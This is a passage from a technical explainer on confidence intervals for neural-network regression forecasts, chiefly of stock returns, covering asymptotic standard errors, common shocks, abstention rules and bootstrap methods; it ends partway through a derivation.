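# Confidence intervals for neural-network predictions, and decision rules that abstain when uncertainty is high

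## What is uncertain in a neural network's prediction, and what abstaining means

A neural network trained for regression turns a list of inputs into one number, an estimate of the average outcome for cases with those inputs. It might predict the length of a hospital stay from a patient's test results, or a stock's return next month from the company's accounts and recent share prices. The network gives no error bar with its estimate, and people usually act on the estimate as if it were exact. A different sample of training data would have produced a different number, sometimes different enough to reverse the decision.

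Statisticians measure that sensitivity with a confidence interval around the prediction. Someone who has the interval can use it to decide when to abstain, which means taking a default action (no trade, no answer, referral to a person) instead of the action the prediction suggests. In *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing*, Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025) derived confidence intervals for neural-network forecasts of stock returns and built a portfolio rule that leaves a stock alone when its interval is too wide. They observe that earlier work on machine learning and asset prices typically treated the forecasts as true values.

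### The regression

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. The model is

y = g(x) + e

where g(x) is the true average of y among cases with inputs x, and e is whatever is left over, which averages zero at every x. Nobody observes g. The analyst has a sample of past cases (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), picks a network architecture, and adjusts the weights to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

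ĝ = the network function f that minimises Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

A network trained on squared error estimates the conditional average g(x), because that function has the smallest expected squared error. One trained on absolute error would estimate the conditional median, which differs from the average when the outcome is skewed.

In the stock-market version, y is a stock's excess return, which is its monthly return minus the return on a risk-free asset, and x contains characteristics known to investors before the month began, such as momentum and volatility. Liao and colleagues train one network on the sum of squared errors across all stocks and months, then feed it the latest characteristics to forecast next month's excess return.

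### Four sources of error

A prediction's error is the difference between the outcome and the prediction, y − ĝ(x). Part of this error is outcome noise, e, which would remain even if we knew g exactly. For example, two companies may look identical on every recorded characteristic, but one of them loses a lawsuit during the month. The machine-learning literature calls this noise aleatoric uncertainty. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) define it as the variance of y given x, and they stress that it depends on which inputs the analyst recorded. Someone who could measure a die's starting position and every rotation could in principle predict the roll, even though a die roll is the textbook case of pure chance.

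Estimation uncertainty is how much ĝ(x) would change if the analyst trained the network on another sample from the same source. A network trained on thirty other years of the same market might forecast 0.3% where this one forecasts 0.6%. Many authors call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, though usage varies, and Gruber and colleagues apply the word to all uncertainty except outcome noise.

Neural networks add a source of error that ordinary linear regression does not have. Training starts from random weights and usually processes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data might forecast 0.5% and 0.7%. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, treat this training randomness separately because it would persist even with unlimited data.

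Bias is the gap between g(x) and the average of ĝ(x) over many samples and training runs. A network too small to follow a sharp bend in g might make forecasts that are too high for the smallest companies, whichever sample it learned from. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, write a network's error as the sum of estimation error, bias and noise, and note that bias shifts the forecast without adding to its variance. A method that measures only spread will therefore not detect it.

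For squared error the pieces fit together in a standard formula:

expected squared error at x = Var(y | x) + Var(ĝ(x)) + bias(x)²

The first term is outcome noise. The middle term contains both estimation uncertainty and training randomness. Huang and colleagues show that averaging the predictions of m networks trained on the same data leaves the estimation variance unchanged and divides the training variance by m. If estimation uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.4% and training randomness has one of 0.3%, the combined standard deviation is 0.5% for a single network and 0.41% for an average of nine, and no number of networks will bring it below 0.4%.

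The remedy therefore depends on the source of the uncertainty. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021), an earlier draft of that work, recommends more training effort where training noise dominates and more data where data noise dominates. Neither reduces outcome noise, so the analyst needs new input variables for that.

Researchers disagree about how much bias matters for large networks. Huang and colleagues say it is usually negligible for a sufficiently wide network, because such a network can approximate any continuous function. Gruber and colleagues reject the general form of that argument because it assumes the analyst has every relevant input, measured without error. Much of the dispute is about which quantity the network is meant to estimate. A flexible network can come very close to g(x), the average outcome given the recorded inputs. But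 g(x) averages over everything unrecorded, so it may be far from the true value for a particular company or patient, and an interval for g(x) does not account for that error.

### Two intervals around one forecast

Suppose an investor's network forecasts an excess return of 0.6% for a stock next month. The standard error of the forecast is 0.4%, and the stock's monthly returns scatter around their true average with a standard deviation of 5%. The numbers are invented, but it matters that the noise in returns is more than ten times the standard error. The investor has also averaged enough networks to make training randomness negligible.

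The 0.4% is the forecast's standard error. If we drew many training samples from the same source and trained a network on each, the resulting forecasts for this stock would form the sampling distribution, whose standard deviation is the standard error. The analyst has only one sample and must estimate this spread indirectly. Asymptotic theory gives the shape that the sampling distribution approaches as the sample grows, usually a normal curve, and a formula for its standard deviation. The analyst fills in the formula with quantities estimated from the one sample. With the bootstrap, the analyst instead generates many artificial samples from the original data, retrains the network on each, and uses the spread of the retrained forecasts to estimate the spread across real samples.

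With a normal sampling distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the forecast:

0.6% ± 1.96 × 0.4%, or about −0.18% to 1.38%

The 95% interval from −0.18% to 1.38% has a half-width, written q, of 0.78%. Its target is g(x), the true average return for a stock with these characteristics. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval built this way contains g(x), and it is 95% for a sound 95% interval. Because coverage describes the procedure, it does not imply a 95% probability that g(x) lies in this particular interval, though people often read it that way. Bias in the network's predictions reduces coverage by shifting the interval's center away from g(x). If the bias were as large as one standard error, here 0.4%, the nominal 95% interval would contain g(x) only about 83% of the time.

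A prediction interval has a different target, the return that the stock will actually earn next month. It must allow for the forecast's error and for the noise, whose variances add:

0.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.4² + 5²)%, or about −9.2% to 10.4%

Using the multiplier 1.96 now also requires assuming that the noise is normal, which is optimistic for stock returns. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that build prediction intervals from past errors, avoids that assumption. Gruber and colleagues give the exact prediction interval for linear regression, whose half-width is proportional to √(1 + h). The 1 represents the noise in the next outcome, and h represents the error in the fitted line, which shrinks as data accumulate. Without the 1, the formula gives the half-width of the confidence interval.

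More data therefore narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. If the investor found enough additional history to halve the standard error to 0.2%, the confidence interval would narrow to 0.21%–0.99% and no longer include zero. The prediction interval would still be −9.2% to 10.4%, to one decimal place.

### Which interval a decision needs

The result of a fund that makes hundreds of similar bets depends on their average return. If the noise in 400 such bets is independent, averaging reduces its standard deviation to 0.25% per bet, but a forecasting error of 0.4% that all the bets share stays at 0.4%. The fund needs to know whether the average return is positive, which the confidence interval addresses. The prediction interval would be useless as a filter because it includes zero for any forecast below about 9.8% a month, so a fund that waited for it to exclude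 zero would hardly ever trade. Even an investor who knew for certain that the average monthly return was 0.6% would lose money in about 45 months out of 100.

Noise matters more to someone who must sell next month to repay a loan and cannot afford to lose more than 8%. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance of such a loss is about 4%, nearly all of it from the noise, so a better estimate of the average would not help much. A doctor deciding how to treat one patient can be in the same position, because that patient's outcome may differ from the average for similar patients.

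People easily confuse uncertainty about an average with the spread of individual outcomes. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) asked participants to imagine competing for 250 "Ice Dollars" by sliding a boulder farthest. They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, against 100 for the standard one, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres for both. The special boulder would win about 57% of the time, so renting it was worth roughly 17 Ice Dollars to a risk-neutral contestant. Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals, which extended about one metre to either side of each mean, while others saw 95% prediction intervals, which extended about 30 metres. Those who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more for the special boulder and overestimated its advantage by more.

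In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found that even experts, including medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty, overestimated treatment effects when a chart showed only the precision of the estimate. They read the charts more accurately when these also showed how much individual outcomes varied. Anyone reporting a network's forecast can easily show both.

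### Acting on the number, and declining to

The plug-in rule treats the point prediction as the truth. In its crudest form the investor buys whenever the forecast is positive. Finance textbooks have a more careful form, in which an investor weighs expected return against variance and puts into the stock the share of wealth

w = forecast / (γσ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of returns and γ measures dislike of risk. With γ = 5 the running example gives 0.006 / (5 × 0.05²), or 48% of wealth. This investor is cautious about the 5% noise. The 0.4% standard error does not appear in the formula at all, and she would hold the same 48% if it were 4%.

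For this investor, abstaining means holding the risk-free asset. Under a simple abstaining rule, she stays out of the stock whenever the confidence interval includes zero, which happens when the forecast lies between −q and q, the rule's no-action range. Her forecast is 0.6% and the half-width q is 0.78%, so she stays out. Medicine and image recognition also use abstaining rules. Gruber and colleagues describe classifiers with a "reject option", which issue a warning instead of a label when confidence falls below a threshold.

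The classic case for an investor who already allows for risk to treat the standard error as a separate matter comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in a proportion that the player does not know. The player bets on a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colours match and nothing otherwise. Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mixture for either colour.

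No assignment of probabilities fits that pattern. Let p be the player's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that p is below one half, but preferring it for a bet on black implies that 1 − p is below one half, so p is above one half. The player is responding to how well she knows the odds as well as to the odds themselves. Economists call this uncertainty aversion, a preference, other things equal, for actions whose results depend less on poorly known quantities. A risk-averse investor dislikes the 5% noise even when she knows the average, while an uncertainty-averse investor also dislikes knowing the average only to within a standard error of 0.4%.

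Ellsberg's evidence was informal, because he put hypothetical questions to colleagues and seminar audiences, but he noted that a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman strongly supported the pattern. A few people preferred the unknown urn, and the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the standard theory. Leonard Savage, however, showed the pattern even though it violates his own axioms.

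A good objection to preferring the known urn is that a player who can choose her colour can toss a coin for it, which gives her a one-half chance of winning the unknown-urn bet whatever the urn contains. Ellsberg conceded that this option might change people's choices. An investor could likewise toss a coin to decide whether to buy the stock or sell it short (borrowing shares to profit from a fall). Her expected excess return would be zero whatever the true average. Holding the risk-free asset also gives an excess return of zero, but without the 5% noise, so abstaining is the better hedge against not knowing the average.

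The urns are related to statistics through sample size. When Ellsberg supposed that the player had first drawn two balls from the unknown urn, one red and one black, the preference for the known urn weakened somewhat but did not go away. He suggested that when all the information comes from samples, ambiguity (his word for poorly known odds) might be closely and inversely related to sample size. Standard errors also shrink as the sample grows. But he thought sample size was an incomplete guide, since plentiful evidence can be unreliable or conflicting. A confidence interval has the same limitation, because it measures the uncertainty due to a finite sample and assumes that next month's market resembles the one in the data.

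### When should the width matter?

In the textbook account, an investor who is not uncertainty-averse should hardly ever abstain. She can treat estimation uncertainty as a little extra variance, which raises σ² in her formula from 25 to 25.16 (in squared percentage points) and lowers her holding from 48% of wealth to 47.7%.

The weakness of that calculation is that it takes 0.6% as the best guess however noisy the forecast is. If experience suggests that true averages for such stocks cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4%, a forecast with a standard error of 0.4% should get only half weight, and the best guess drops to 0.3%. Picking the highest forecast from a long list makes the overestimate larger. Among 1,000 stocks whose true average excess return is zero, with independent forecasting errors and the same 0.4% standard error, the top forecast would be about 1.3% on average,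 all of it error. The width of the interval therefore matters a good deal here, even to someone who doesn't mind unknown odds.

This still doesn't mean she should abstain. A best guess of 0.3% justifies a smaller holding, and it justifies holding nothing only if trading costs more than 0.3%. If trading is free, she needs another reason to stay out entirely, such as uncertainty aversion or a limit on how often she is willing to act on a false signal. The worst-case rule formalizes uncertainty aversion by picking the action whose worst result over the confidence interval is best. But if the true average is 0.6%, then each month she stays out she forgoes, on average, 0.6% of the sum she would have invested. She has to decide how wide the interval must be before she accepts that loss.

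## Deriving a standard error from asymptotic theory

An investor cannot decide how wide an interval is too wide until she has a standard error to build it from. For a regression with a few coefficients, the usual way to get one is the delta method. Let the forecast be f(x; θ), where θ is the list of coefficients, and suppose the estimate θ̂ is approximately normal around the true θ, with covariance matrix C. A smooth function is nearly straight over short distances, so

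f(x; θ̂) − f(x; θ) ≈ d′(θ̂ − θ)

where d holds the slope of the forecast with respect to each coefficient. The standard error of the forecast is then √(d′Cd). For the straight line a + bx at x = 2, with independent standard errors of 0.3 for a and 0.1 for b, it comes to √(0.3² + 2² × 0.1²), or 0.36.

*Generalized Neural Distributional Regression* (2026) applies the delta method to a model that combines ordinary regression with a neural network. The method gives a symmetric interval on an unbounded scale. Converting its endpoints to the natural scale keeps intervals for variances positive and intervals for probabilities between 0 and 1, and usually makes them asymmetric.

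The delta method works only if θ̂ settles near one true θ as data accumulate. The weights of a network generally do not.

### Weights without true values

Two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing any forecast. A layer of four neurons has 24 orderings, so a network with three such layers has at least 13,824 settings of its weights that compute the same function. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the forecasts unchanged. If the network has more neurons than the true function needs, a spare neuron with an outgoing weight of zero can have any incoming weights. The sum of squared errors is then flat in some directions, and the matrix that the delta method must invert to obtain C has no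 inverse.

*Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (2019) uses simulated data from a network with two hidden neurons to illustrate the problem. Training a network of the same shape for 30,000 iterations did not reliably recover the true weights, and the paper concludes that theoretical results should be about the fitted function instead.

Another problem is that a network of fixed size usually cannot match g exactly. To remove the resulting bias, statisticians let the network, and therefore the list θ, grow with the sample size. They call such a growing family of functions a sieve.

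### From weights to functions

Chen and White (1999), in *Improved rates and asymptotic normality for nonparametric neural network estimators*, worked with the fitted function directly. They showed that the best network with one hidden layer of r neurons approximates a suitably smooth function with an error of order r^(−1/2 − α/(d+1)), where d is the number of inputs and α, between 0 and 1, measures smoothness. When r grows at the right speed with the sample size n, the typical error of the trained network falls slightly faster than n^(−1/4). The square of this error is then smaller than 1/√n, the usual size of a standard error, so the nonlinear terms omitted from a linear approximation become negligible. With many inputs, the rate is only barely faster than n^(−1/4). With 80, for example, it is at best about n^(−0.253), ignoring logarithmic factors.

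Chen and White used that rate to prove approximate normality for quantities that depend smoothly on the whole function, such as its average slope. Proving it for a forecast, which is the function's value at one point x, requires a device called a Riesz representer.

Define the inner product of two functions h and k as the average of h(z)k(z) over the population of inputs z, and write it ⟨h, k⟩. The representer of the point x is a function r_x for which

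⟨h, r_x⟩ = h(x) for every h in the family

The representer turns evaluating h at x into taking an average over the whole population. Suppose the family contains only functions that are constant within each of ten equally large groups of companies. The representer is then 10 inside x's group and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by h and averaging over the population gives 10 × 1/10 × h(x), which is h(x). If the family contains only constants, the representer is 1 everywhere.

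For functions built from K fixed components b(z) = (b₁(z), …, b_K(z)), there is an explicit formula, which *Optimal Uniform Convergence Rates and Asymptotic Normality for Series Estimators* (2014) gives:

r_x(z) = b(z)′ G⁻¹ b(x), where G is the population average of b(z)b(z)′

The rest of the derivation uses the fact that ĝ minimises the sum of squared errors. If it does, adding a small multiple of r_x to ĝ cannot improve the fit, so the residuals must be uncorrelated with r_x:

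(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ)) r_x(xᵢ) = 0

This is the first-order condition familiar from linear regression, where residuals are uncorrelated with every regressor. Replacing yᵢ with g(xᵢ) + eᵢ and rearranging gives

(1/n) Σ (ĝ(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) r_x(xᵢ) = (1/n) Σ eᵢ r_x(xᵢ)

The left side is a sample average. In a large sample it is close to the population average ⟨ĝ − g, r_x⟩, which equals ĝ(x) − g(x) if the family can represent g closely. Hence

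ĝ(x) − g(x) ≈ (1/n) Σ eᵢ r_x(xᵢ)

The forecast's error is an average of the noise in the training data, weighted by the representer. In the example with ten groups, the error is the average noise among the training cases in x's group. By the central limit theorem, such an average is approximately normal, and its variance can be estimated without knowing the network's parameters.

### Why the choice of network drops out

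The last formula depends only on the noise, the inputs and the representer, so it is the same whatever method produced ĝ. Liao and colleagues use this to avoid working out a representer for neural networks, which would be very hard. They define r_x on a family that contains both the network functions and Fourier series, which are weighted sums of sines and cosines. Both methods minimise the same squared error on the same data, so both have the same leading error (Theorem 1). The gap between their forecasts is therefore much smaller than the error they share.

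The result has precedents. Newey (1994), in *The Asymptotic Variance of Semiparametric Estimators*, showed that the asymptotic variance of an estimate that relies on an unknown function does not depend on the nonparametric method used to estimate that function. In a November 2024 draft, Liao and colleagues called the variance in Chen and White's result "neural network free" in the same sense. That draft used B-splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomials), whereas the later version uses Fourier series.

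Even if flexible methods all have the same standard error, Liao and colleagues argue that a network is worth training because it can have less bias. The number of terms a Fourier series needs to approximate a function grows rapidly with the number of inputs, whereas a network can exploit the possibility that the function depends on only a few combinations of them.

### Common shocks

The formula for independent data would badly overstate what a stock-market forecaster knows. Returns in the same month move together because companies share exposure to the same market-wide forces, which finance calls factors. In the model that Liao and colleagues use, the noise in the return of stock i in month t is

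e_it = β(x_i,t−1)′v_t + u_it

where v_t is the surprise in the factors that month, β is the stock's exposure to them, and u_it is specific to the company. Putting this into the weighted average of errors, they find

forecast error ≈ (1/T) Σ B_t−1 v_t

where B_t−1 is the average across stocks of the representer times the exposure. The company-specific noise has dropped out because it averages away across N stocks. The factor surprises do not average away across stocks, since all stocks in a month share them, and only more months reduce their effect. The error therefore shrinks like 1/√T, even though the network trained on N × T observations.

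The representer makes this easier to interpret. If the family can represent the exposures, then averaging r_x times β over many stocks gives approximately β(x), the exposure of the stock being forecast. The forecast error becomes

ĝ(x) − g(x) ≈ β(x)′ × (average factor surprise over the sample)

Suppose the market happened to return 0.3 percentage points a month more than its long-run average during the training years. The network will then overpredict a stock's monthly return by 0.3 points if its exposure is 1, and by 0.45 points if its exposure is 1.5. We cannot detect this mistake by adding data on more companies, because the same lucky years raised all their returns.

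A forecast that uses only a constant shows the size of the effect. In this example, there are N = 500 stocks and T = 240 months, each stock's monthly return has a standard deviation of 10%, and the average return across the 500 stocks has a standard deviation of 4.5%. The 4.5% is realistic, since an equal-weighted portfolio of the 500 largest stocks in Liao and colleagues' data had a standard deviation of about 4.4% a month. The representer is 1, so the forecast is the average of all 120,000 returns.

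- Treating all 120,000 returns as independent gives a standard error of 10% / √120,000, or about 0.029%.
- Treating only the months as independent gives 4.5% / √240, or about 0.29%.

The correct standard error is ten times the naive one. A nominal 95% interval built from the naive standard error would contain the true average only about 15% of the time. If the grand average were 0.5% a month, the naive interval would run from 0.44% to 0.56%, and an investor would feel sure of a positive return. The correct interval would run from −0.07% to 1.07%, which includes zero.

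The 120,000 returns give about as precise an estimate as 1,200 independent ones would. Using ten times as many stocks with the same correlations would leave the standard error at 0.29%, to two decimal places. Halving the standard error would take 960 months of data, or 80 years.

The theory assumes that g stays the same throughout, though, and the market of 80 years ago may have little in common with today's. In *Robust Stock Index Return Predictions Using Deep Learning*, Jagannathan, Liao and Neuhierl try to use shorter histories. They train a separate network on each month's cross-section of companies and use the results to recover the factors that drive companies' book-to-market ratios. A large cross-section is enough for that step, however short the history, but they still need many months of data to learn how those factors predict the market index.

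### The closed-form standard error

Liao and colleagues turn the theory into a formula that requires one trained network and one linear regression. Let Φ(z) be the list of Fourier terms evaluated at the inputs z, and let Ψ be the matrix that stacks those lists for all N × T training observations. For a forecast at x, give each training observation the weight

a_it = Φ(x_i,t−1)′ (Ψ′Ψ)⁻¹ Φ(x)

The standard error, their equation 2.11 for the case of a single stock, is then

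SE = √( Σ_t ( Σ_i a_it ê_it )² )

where ê_it is the residual for stock i in month t. For a portfolio, the weighted average of the stocks' Fourier terms replaces Φ(x).

The weights a_it come from the Fourier regression. Multiplying them by N × T gives the sample version of the representer formula b(z)′G⁻¹b(x), where the components of b are Fourier terms. The residuals and the forecast at the center of the interval come from the network. The Fourier regression's own forecasts are never used.

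The formula accounts for common shocks by summing the weighted residuals of all stocks in a month before squaring. This inner sum is large in a month when most stocks beat their forecasts. A formula for independent data would square each residual first, which discards the tendency of stocks to err in the same direction. In the constant-only case, every weight is 1/(NT), the inner sum is the month's average residual divided by T, and the formula gives the 0.29% found above.

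Theorem 2 justifies the mixture by showing that the network's forecast error divided by this standard error approaches a standard normal distribution. The forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard errors therefore has 95% coverage in the limit.

### Do the conditions hold?

Both theorems assume that ĝ exactly minimises squared error, but real training stops short of that. If training ends with a mean squared error δ above the minimum, the proof's first-order condition can fail by up to √(δA), where A is the mean square of the representer. With A = 1 and returns as noisy as in the illustration, that failure could equal the whole standard error of 0.29% when δ is only 0.084, on a total mean squared error of about 100. For the failure to be small, the mean squared error would have to be well within 0.1% of its minimum, and closer still when A is larger. This is a worst case, and most ways of missing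 the minimum would do less harm. Liao and colleagues trained their empirical networks for 100 passes over the data with a small penalty on large weights, which does not guarantee a near-exact minimum. They note that a light penalty is harmless but that a heavy one, as in the lasso, introduces bias and changes the theory.

An exact minimiser also leaves no room for training randomness, so the formula does not count it.

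Approximation bias must vanish faster than 1/√T, so that it is small compared with the standard error. Theorem 2 requires this of the Fourier series as well as the network. But the reason for using a network is that a Fourier series is too biased when there are many inputs, and on any dataset where that is true, one of the theorem's assumptions fails. On other datasets, the Fourier series would forecast about as well as the network.

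Liao and colleagues reply that the Fourier bias does not affect the Fourier variance, which is the only part they use. This is reasonable for common shocks, because capturing the shocks' contribution requires the Fourier terms to represent the exposures β(x), which may be simpler than the full function g. But the argument goes beyond the theorem as stated.

The proofs also assume that, given the characteristics, shocks are independent from month to month and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and that characteristics are independent across companies. But stock returns have heavy tails, volatile months tend to follow one another, and companies in the same industry often have similar accounts. These departures seem less serious than ignoring common shocks, since the formula allows volatility to differ between months, but they make the normal approximation less reliable with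 240 months of data.

The hardest condition to satisfy limits the size of the network. Its complexity p, multiplied by log(NT), must be small compared with √T. For a network of width J and depth L, Liao and colleagues put p at the order of J²L². In their own simulation they trained networks with three layers of 4 neurons on 500 stocks and 240 months, which gives

p ≈ 4² × 3² = 144

p × log(NT) ≈ 144 × 11.7 ≈ 1,680

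√T ≈ 15.5

The left side should be much smaller than the right, but it is more than a hundred times larger. With 500 stocks, the two sides would become equal after roughly ten million months. Even for a model with a complexity of 1, the left side would be 11.7.

"Of the order of" leaves a constant unspecified, so this is not a strict violation. But the constant would have to be below 1/100 just to make the two sides equal, and the figure of 144 ignores the network's 80 inputs. With those inputs, the network has 369 weights, far fewer than the 120,000 stock-months but more than the 240 months, which are the relevant sample size when common shocks dominate. The theory explicitly excludes overparameterised networks, those with more weights than data, which need different methods.

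These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the formula may still work when they don't hold. In the simulation, the standardized forecast errors did follow the normal curve closely. The support for using the formula with a network and sample of this size therefore comes from experiment. But the experiment covered a favourable case, the average expected return of all 500 stocks, which is much less demanding than a forecast for one company. The representer of such an average is close to 1 when characteristics have a similar distribution every month, so the problem is nearly the constant-only one.

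### Forecasting a single stock

To prove Theorem 1, Liao and colleagues rely on the standard fact that evaluating a function at a point is a bounded operation on a finite-dimensional space, so a representer exists. *Inference on Time Series Nonparametric Conditional Moment Restrictions Using General Sieves* (2023) takes the same step for general nonlinear families. But Lemma 8 in the proof of Theorem 1 also requires the mean square of the representer to stay below a fixed limit as the family of functions grows with the sample.

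That is implausible for a single point. In the example with ten groups, the representer is 10 on a tenth of the population, so its mean square is 10. With a hundred groups, it is 100. For any family built from K components, the mean square of r_x, averaged over all points x in the population, is exactly K. So when a family grows to eliminate bias, its representers grow too. The proof of Theorem 2 allows the Fourier weights to grow with the square root of the number of Fourier terms.

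The problem is worse when the neurons are trainable, because three ReLU neurons can form a tent function that is 1 at x and 0 outside an arbitrarily narrow interval. As the interval narrows, the tent's mean square over the population goes to zero while its value at x stays at 1, so no single representer can reproduce these values at x. Sums of network functions with freely adjustable neurons therefore do not form a finite-dimensional space, as the proof assumes they do. One could repair this by studying only small changes around the best-fitting weights, which span at most as many dimensions as there are weights. The representer's mean square would then, on average, be at most the number of weights, but that number also grows.

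In classical theory, too, a function's value at a single point is hard to estimate. *Optimal Uniform Convergence Rates and Asymptotic Normality for Series Estimators* calls a quantity irregular when the mean square of its representer grows without limit, and *Sieve Wald and QLR Inferences on Semi/nonparametric Conditional Moment Models* (2014) shows that irregular quantities cannot be estimated at the root-n rate, n^(−0.5). The best rate for a function with s derivatives and d inputs is about n^(−s/(2s+d)). With s = 2 and one input, this is n^(−0.4), close to the root-n rate. With 80 inputs it is n^(−0.024), so a hundred times more data would reduce the error by only about a tenth. Networks can achieve a faster rate if the function depends on only a few combinations of the inputs.

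An interval can be valid even when the estimator converges slowly. Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva (2026), in *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, study networks whose hidden neurons are drawn at random and then frozen, leaving only the output layer to be fitted. They name point evaluation as a prime example of an irregular quantity, and prove that the error divided by its standard error can still be approximately normal while the variance grows with the size of the network. *Thin Sets Are Not Equally Thin* (2025) obtains a similar result for another irregular problem, integrals over thin subsets of the input space. In these cases, the variance does not settle at a fixed multiple of 1/n.

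The 1/√T rate for stocks may survive for a different reason, which the proof does not use. The slow part of the problem comes from noise that is specific to companies, and the large number of companies dampens it. Splitting the error into its two parts gives, for a typical stock with one factor,

SE² ≈ β(x)²σ_f² / T + Kσ_u² / (NT)

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the common shock and σ_u that of the company-specific noise. The common part does not depend on K at all, because averaging the representer times the exposure gives β(x) however large the family is. The company-specific part grows with K but has N in its denominator. As long as K is small compared with N, common shocks dominate and the error shrinks like 1/√T, even for one stock.

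In the illustration, σ_f is about 4.5% and σ_u is about 8.9%. For a Fourier regression with K = 20 terms, the company-specific part of the standard error is 0.11%. The total standard error for a stock with β = 1 is 0.31%, barely more than the 0.29% from common shocks alone. The company-specific and common parts are equal when K is about 127. If all 369 of the simulated network's weights counted as separate dimensions, the company-specific part would be 0.49% and the total standard error would be 0.57%.

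The equivalence between networks and Fourier series therefore covers only the common part of the error, not the company-specific part. If a network forecast had a true standard error of 0.57%, a nominal 95% interval built from the Fourier regression's 0.31% would have coverage of about 71%. That is close to the worst case for a typical stock, because trained networks seldom use all their dimensions. Ballarin and colleagues show that a shallow network's features become increasingly redundant as it grows, whether its hidden neurons are random or trained. For random neurons, they also show that a penalty on large weights can hold the effective number of dimensions far below the nominal number. The worst case is more severe for companies with unusual characteristics, because the mean square of their representers is above K.

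The closed-form standard error is therefore most credible for broad portfolios and for networks that use few dimensions relative to the number of stocks. For one unusual company it could be much too small, and a Fourier regression cannot reveal this because it measures its own sensitivity to company-specific noise instead of the network's. Retraining the network on altered data, as the bootstrap does, can measure the network's sensitivity directly. Liao and colleagues recommend computing the standard error both ways and suggest that a cautious user keep the larger one.

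## Building an interval by resampling the data and retraining

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces the formula for a standard error with repeated training on artificial samples. It appeals for neural networks because retraining shows directly how the network responds to different data, so nobody has to work out a representer. The artificial samples are difficult to make because every method assumes something about the noise.

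### Three ways to make an artificial sample

In the pairs bootstrap, the analyst draws n cases with replacement from the n cases in the data. Some cases come up several times and others never, and each keeps its inputs and outcome together. She retrains the network on the resulting sample, records its forecast at x, and repeats this B times. The method assumes that the cases are independent draws from one source. One drawback, which Calvo-Pardo and colleagues point out, is that each network trains on only about 63% of the distinct cases, because the chance that a given case never comes up is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%.

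The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs fixed. The analyst trains the network once, computes the residuals êᵢ = yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ), and adds a randomly drawn residual to each fitted value:

yᵢ* = ĝ(xᵢ) + e*, with e* drawn from ê₁, …, êₙ

The method can assign any residual to any case, so it assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every x. If the cases are stocks, it might assign a biotechnology start-up's residual to a water utility.

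The wild bootstrap avoids that assumption by leaving each residual where it is and multiplying it by a random number:

yᵢ* = ĝ(xᵢ) + êᵢηᵢ

The multiplier ηᵢ has mean zero and variance one. It can be 1 or −1 with equal probability, or a draw from the standard normal distribution. Cases with noisier outcomes stay noisier in the resampled data, but the errors must still be independent across cases.

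*Deep Bootstrap* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the wild bootstrap still depends on a reliable fit and reliable residuals. Overfitting makes residuals too small. In a linear regression with p coefficients and n cases, the residuals' variance is on average 1 − p/n times the variance of the noise, so 500 coefficients and 1,000 cases would make the bootstrap standard error about 29% too small. A network that fits its training data perfectly has residuals of zero, so its interval would have no width. Residuals from cases held out of training avoid this problem.

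Approximation bias is harder to fix. In the artificial samples of the residual and wild bootstraps, the true average is ĝ, which a network of the same shape can reproduce exactly. If the real g has a bend that the network is too small to follow, ĝ lacks that bend, and the spread of the retrained networks around ĝ doesn't reflect the error. The pairs bootstrap doesn't help either, since every retrained network misses the bend in the same way. *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression via Deep Conditional Transformation Models* (2026) proves that a broad class of bootstraps is valid for a statistic built on a neural network. It adds that a network's bias shrinks faster than 1/√n only under rather stringent conditions.

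### The k-step bootstrap

None of the three methods works in its usual form for stock returns, because companies share the same monthly shocks. Liao and colleagues adapt the wild bootstrap by using one multiplier per month, and they shorten the retraining. Their procedure for a portfolio with weights wᵢ is as follows.

1. Train the network on the real data. Call the fitted function ĝ and the portfolio forecast ẑ = Σ wᵢĝ(x_i,T).
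2. Draw a standard normal number η_t for every month t. Multiply the residuals of all stocks in that month by it, and add the results to the fitted values to get artificial returns, y*_it = ĝ(x_i,t−1) + η_t ê_it.
3. Start from the fitted network's weights and train on the artificial returns for k more epochs (passes through the data). Record the new portfolio forecast ẑ*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh draws until there are B new forecasts.
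5. Let q be the 1 − α quantile of the absolute deviations |ẑ* − ẑ|. The interval is ẑ ± q.

If stocks fell 12 percentage points short of their forecasts in a crash and that month's draw is −0.5, they all beat their forecasts by 6 points in the artificial data, so the month still has a large shock shared by all companies. Step 5 uses deviations from ẑ because ẑ is the true answer in the artificial data. This makes the errors ẑ* − ẑ known, and they stand in for the unknown error of ẑ.

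The argument for the method reuses the representer. Liao and colleagues show that, for large samples,

ẑ* − ẑ ≈ (1/T) Σ η_t R_t

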